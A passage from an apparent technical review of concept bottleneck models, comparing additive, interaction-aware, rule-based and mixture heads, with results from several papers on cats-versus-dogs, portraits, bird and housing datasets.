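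The rule "and" is much easier for an additive head. Purifying c1·c2 left one third of its variance in the interaction, so the best additive head has a squared error of 1/16. It predicts −1/4 when neither concept is present, 1/4 when one is, and 3/4 when both are, so a cut-off at 1/2 classifies every image correctly. A logit link also nearly removes the error in the probabilities. The sum 20·(c1 + c2 − 1.5) is 10 when both concepts are present and −10 or lower otherwise, which puts every probability within 0.0001 of the right answer.

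So how much additivity hurts a model depends on the link function and on how one measures error. A classifier loses accuracy only if leaving out the interactions moves the sum to the wrong side of the cut-off. No link function lets an additive head represent exclusive or, because the sums for "striped only" and "red only" must add up to the same total as the sums for "both" and "neither", while the rule needs one total to be positive and the other negative. An additive classifier could still get three of the four combinations right by answering "or", but training on squared or logistic error produces the flat curves instead.

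### When the concepts are correlated

If concepts are correlated, curves can absorb part of the interaction. For two yes-or-no concepts, the squared error of the best additive head is

D² / (1/p00 + 1/p01 + 1/p10 + 1/p11)

where D is the second difference of the rule and each p is the share of images with that combination of concepts. With all four shares at 1/4, this gives 1/16 for "and" and 1/4 for exclusive or. If one combination never occurs, its reciprocal is infinite and the loss is zero. Exclusive or costs nothing, for instance, if the two concepts never appear together, because the rule is then simply c1 + c2.

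A small average loss can hide large errors on unusual images. Suppose 45% of birds have both striped wings and a red breast, 45% have neither, and 5% have each one alone. The loss for "and" falls from 0.0625 to 0.0225. The best additive head is nearly right for birds with both concepts, where it predicts 0.95, and for birds with neither, where it predicts −0.05. But it predicts 0.45 for birds with only one, where the correct answer is 0. These birds are rare, so their errors add little to the average loss. The errors matter more when people correct concept scores, because changing one of two concepts that usually occur together creates this kind of combination.

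### Five concepts for cats and dogs

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, tested heads with interactions on two small sets of concept scores. They asked the language model GPT-5 for the five most important concepts for telling cats from dogs, and it suggested pointed ears, a short snout, almond eyes, a slender body and fine fur. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 portraits labelled by gender, it suggested facial hair, makeup, long hair, an angular face and accessories. CLIP then labelled each image by checking whether it was closer to a phrase for the concept or to a phrase for its opposite. An image network learned to predict these labels, and the heads were fitted to its predicted scores. (The paper calls this independent training, but in Koh and colleagues' terms it is sequential.)

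| AUC | Portraits | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.893 | 0.711 |
| Curves and pairs (NA2M) | 0.922 | 0.851 |
| Curves and pairs (ANOVA-TPNN) | 0.923 | 0.853 |
| Interactions of any order (Bayesian-TPNN) | 0.936 | 0.878 |

The two TPNN (tensor product neural network) models build their terms from soft steps. A soft step is a function of one concept that moves from one level to another around a threshold, with the levels chosen so that it averages to zero over the data. A single step contributes to a concept's curve, a product of two steps to a heatmap, and a product of four to a four-way interaction. Because every step averages to zero, the terms need no purification afterwards, at least if one weights combinations as though the concepts were independent.

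Five concepts form only 31 groups, but 100 concepts form 161,700 triples and 3.9 million groups of four. Bayesian-TPNN therefore searches for useful groups by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly proposes a small random change to the model. It accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how well the new model fits the data and on a preference for few terms with few concepts. A proposal can

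- delete a term;
- add a term for a randomly chosen group of concepts;
- add a term that extends an existing term's group by one concept, while keeping the original term;
- add, remove or swap a concept within a term.

When the search extends a group, it favours concepts that were important in a previously trained network or boosted-tree model. The final prediction averages the predictions of many of the models the search visits.

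Both search aids matter when there are many inputs. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 raw features, most of them useless, Bayesian-TPNN had an AUC of 0.854. This fell to 0.820 without the step that extends existing groups, and to 0.739 when all features were equally likely to be chosen. A NAM had an AUC of 0.644. The search would probably work poorly for a rule like the odd-number one, because no smaller group of its inputs improves the fit, which leaves nothing useful to extend.

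Park and colleagues did not report a model with only curves on the concept scores, so the table does not show how much pairs contribute. The rise from 0.711 to 0.851 on cats and dogs could come from curves, pairs or both. They attribute the further rise to 0.878 to higher-order interactions, but their ranking of the terms supports this only weakly. On the portraits, the five most important terms were all single concepts or pairs. On cats and dogs, one of the top five was a four-way term, but it had less than a tenth of the importance of the top term. Averaging over many models may explain part of the improvement.

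One photograph of a cat shows how interactions can change an explanation. In this model, positive contributions favour "dog" and negative ones favour "cat". Almond eyes contributed +0.62, a short snout +0.18 and a slender body −0.78, which almost cancel out. The interaction between almond eyes and slender body added −0.77 and the four-way interaction −0.36, so the five most important terms together favoured "cat". A reader who looked only at the almond-eye curve would think the eyes made the animal look more like a dog.

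The explanation also depends on the model used. The pair of slender body and fine fur was the most important term for cats and dogs in ANOVA-TPNN but was not among the top five in Bayesian-TPNN.

### Measuring interaction before choosing a head

A designer with precomputed concept scores can train an unrestricted head first and measure how much it relies on interactions. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proposes a test that needs four evaluations of the network. Take the scores of two images, x and z. Swap the score of concept i between them to get two mixtures: x′, which is x with z's score for that concept, and z′, which is z with x's. Then compute

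Q = F(x) − F(x′) − F(z′) + F(z)

Q is zero for every concept and every pair of inputs if and only if F is additive. Unlike the second difference for a chosen pair, this test compares one concept with all the others at once, so 112 concepts need 112 tests instead of 6,216. However, a large Q doesn't show which other concept is involved. Di Cecco describes but does not use a version that would narrow this down by swapping two concepts at a time, with eight evaluations.

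The mixed second derivative would be a poor substitute for the four-point test in a ReLU network. The network is piecewise linear, so this derivative is zero almost everywhere, even when the inputs interact strongly. The four-point test can detect such interactions because it compares inputs that can lie on different linear pieces.

If the concepts are independent, the test's average of Q² for concept i is four times the variance of all the interaction terms that include it. For exclusive or, Q is 2 or −2 for a quarter of all pairs of images and zero for the rest, so the average of Q² is 1, and a quarter of that is the 1/4 that the additive head loses. With more than two concepts, the additive loss is at least a quarter of the largest concept average and at most an eighth of the sum of the averages, because every interaction involves two or more concepts. For a classifier with a logit link,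 the calculation should use the logit.

There are two reasons to treat the result with caution. First, two of the four inputs are mixtures, and if concepts are correlated, a mixture may combine properties that never occur together, in which case the network's output is extrapolation. Second, networks also learn unnecessary interactions, so a large Q does not prove that an additive head would do badly.

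Di Cecco's answer to the latter problem is to use Q as a training penalty:

prediction error + λ · (average of Q²)

Each training step estimates the average from four randomly chosen inputs, swapping scores between cases in the same batch. On the raw features of the California housing data, λ = 0.1 removed 91% of a small network's interactions and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of them, with λ = 300, raised it to 0.470. Most of the network's interactions were therefore unnecessary, and removing the last few caused most of the increase in error.

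The next table gives squared errors on six datasets of raw features. Boosted stumps are trees with a single split, so their sum is a GAM.

| Dataset (cases) | Unrestricted network | Penalty, λ = 1 | NAM | Boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (20,433) | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.338 |
| Abalone (4,177) | 4.74 | 4.40 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Red wine quality (1,599) | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.500 | 0.412 |
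| Concrete strength (1,030) | 64.2 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 32.3 |
| Daily bicycle rentals (728) | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.478 | 0.425 |
| Boston house prices (506) | 9.90 | 10.65 | 15.91 | 13.27 |

The penalised networks kept 15% of the unrestricted networks' interactions on average. On the concrete dataset, the NAM had a higher error than the unrestricted network, but the stumps, which are also additive, had half that network's error. So if one additive head does badly, it is worth trying another kind before concluding that interactions are the cause.

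Additivity can also help when data are scarce, because it stops a model from learning accidental interactions. In three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients, nearly all the additive models did better than the unrestricted network. (Di Cecco writes that all of them did, but on the diabetes progression data the stumps had an error of 0.332 and the network 0.320.)

Choosing λ for accuracy alone defeats its purpose of limiting interactions. On the California data, an automatic search chose a λ of about 0.06, which recovered most of the unrestricted network's accuracy by restoring most of the interactions. The size of an interaction in an ordinary network also poorly predicts whether it is needed. In one run, average occupancy had the smallest interactions before the penalty took effect and the largest at the end, while those of latitude and longitude shrank more than a thousandfold. Over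 20 runs on four datasets, the average rank correlation between initial and final sizes was only 0.25.

### Curves that depend on other concepts

One way to keep the interactions is to give each concept several curves and let the other concepts determine which applies. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) calls such a model a conditionally additive local model, or CALM. To represent exclusive or, a CALM would have two curves for "red breast", a rising one for birds with plain wings and a falling one for birds with striped wings.

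Fitting a CALM starts with training a black-box model, usually boosted trees. For each feature, the method then searches for thresholds on the other features that divide the data into regions where the feature has a more consistent effect. It keeps the divisions that help most in reproducing the black box's predictions, then fits one curve per region to the observed outcomes. By default, each region has at most two conditions, so a feature has at most four curves.

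On 24 datasets of raw features, CALM was more accurate than a curves-only EBM on 11 and about equal on 13. Against an EBM with pairs, it was more accurate on one, about equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. Where XGBoost beat the curves-only EBM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. It added about eight curves on average, while the EBM with pairs added 14 or 15 heatmaps. Allowing three conditions per region instead of two closed more of the gap, up to 49% on numeric tasks, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

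A CALM is harder to read than a model with one curve per feature, mainly because changing one feature can make another's contribution jump, and the first feature's curve doesn't include that jump. In a CALM for bicycle rentals, temperature has one curve for the early hours and another from 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes temperature's contribution as well as the hour's own. The plot for the hour marks this point with a dotted line, and crossing it adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change that the curve shows. With concept scores, a correction that crossed a threshold would also change another concept's contribution, so one graph would no longer give the full effect of an intervention. A noisy score that wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 might also keep switching another concept's curve.

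In a study, 25 participants used these plots to answer questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not balance the order in which participants saw the two models, and the questions covered only one feature.

*Neural Additive Experts* blends several curves for each feature instead of switching between them. Each curve comes from a small network called an expert. A gate takes all the features as input and gives each expert a weight, with the weights for each feature adding up to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its curves, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. A reader sees this range as a band, which a penalty on the differences between experts makes narrower.

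The California housing results show how much accuracy comes from the width of the band. "Additivity" in the table is the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features.

| Penalty | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the default) | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

At the default setting, the model was more accurate than NA2M (error 0.492) and nearly as accurate as XGBoost (0.443). The paper argues that it is also easier to read than a model with pairwise terms, because it needs only one plot per feature. But at that setting, a feature's value explains little more than half of the variation in its contribution. The rest depends on the gate, which the plot does not show. The band does guarantee limits on each contribution, which could be enough for someone who only needs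 to check that a concept can never count against a diagnosis.

### Rules and formulas

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) give up curves altogether in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They round each concept score to 0 or 1 and train a sum of small decision trees to imitate an existing head. The algorithm grows the trees greedily, one split at a time, and limits each interaction to three concepts. A prediction is then a sum of short rules, such as one that adds 0.8 if the bird has striped wings, a red breast and no crest.

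| Task | Original head | Its score | Tree sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (accuracy) | Linear | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| TravelingBirds (accuracy) | Linear | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| News topics (accuracy) | Transformer | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Restaurant ratings (variance explained) | Transformer | 0.868 | 0.871 |

TravelingBirds uses the CUB birds but changes the backgrounds between training and testing. On the text tasks, the trees replaced a large transformer head with almost no loss. On the birds, they scored about four points lower than a linear head, which was already readable. The rounding is a likely cause, because XGBoost did no better on the same rounded scores.

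The trees were more useful for interventions. For each image, Shen and colleagues rank the rules that apply by how much their contributions vary between the possible answers, and a person checks the concepts in the top rules. On CUB, the tree sum overtook the linear head after corrections to three groups of concepts. On TravelingBirds, it needed seven groups to match what the linear head achieved with 30. Each group can contain three concepts, so a person may have to check more concepts than groups. Part of the benefit comes from setting each corrected concept to 0 or 1 instead of a percentile of the training scores.

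De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, use one to five formulas and a selector network that chooses among them for each input. The formulas can be linear, or an automatic search can build them from operations the user allows. Before the search, the researchers train the selector together with a neural network in place of each formula. This divides the training data into groups, and the search then looks for a short formula to fit each group.

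In one test, the model predicted a pendulum's horizontal position from an image. With only addition and subtraction, the typical error was 3.80. With sines and other functions allowed, it was 0.46, the same as for a mixture of neural networks, and the search found the correct formula, 8·sin(θ) + 10. But this formula depends on a single concept, the angle, so one shape function could express it too. Arithmetic word problems are a better test of interactions, because the right operation changes from problem to problem. Allowing multiplication reduced the error on these problems from 2.73 to 1.29, compared with 1.05 for the neural networks. The formulas had 24 symbols in total, compared with the equivalent of 3,592 for the networks.

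The weak point is the selector, which De Santis and colleagues acknowledge is a black box. It also takes the original image as input, so it can bypass the concepts. For a yes-or-no question, it could do this with two fully readable formulas, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", and its choice between them would be the whole decision. De Santis and colleagues found that extra formulas helped when they removed some of the concepts. They present this as an advantage, but it would also be expected if the selector were supplying the missing information itself. A CALM avoids this problem because it chooses its curves with visible thresholds on its own inputs.

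### Changing the concepts

A designer can choose concepts that interact less instead of adding terms to the head. If a species is the only one with both striped wings and a red breast, "striped wings with a red breast" can be its own concept, and a single weight is enough to identify the species. A single weight is also enough for exclusive or if the list of concepts includes "exactly one of the two markings".

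The best evidence on changing the concept list comes from Park and colleagues, who asked GPT-5 for five more concepts and fitted a linear head to all ten. On cats and dogs, the linear head's AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.869, above the 0.851 that NA2M reached with the original five. On the portraits, it rose only from 0.893 to 0.899, well below NA2M's 0.922. Park and colleagues conclude that higher-order interactions matter more than extra concepts, because Bayesian-TPNN still had a higher AUC on both tasks. But its lead on cats and dogs was only 0.009, and the linear head's ten weights are far easier to read than a four-way interaction.

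The new concepts also bring in new information, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original interaction they replaced. Some of that information may be the answer itself. One of the new concepts for cats and dogs was "retractable claws (hidden)", which a photograph can't show, so a high score probably means that CLIP recognised a cat.

Combined concepts carry a similar risk because they move the interaction from the inspectable head into the opaque encoder. In the extreme case, the concept list could include the name of each species, and the encoder would do all the classification. Interventions also become more awkward, since someone who corrects "red breast" must also correct "striped wings with a red breast" to keep the two scores consistent. The model could update the combined score automatically by multiplying the scores of its two parts, but this would reintroduce a pair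 term, in the simple form that SPAM uses.
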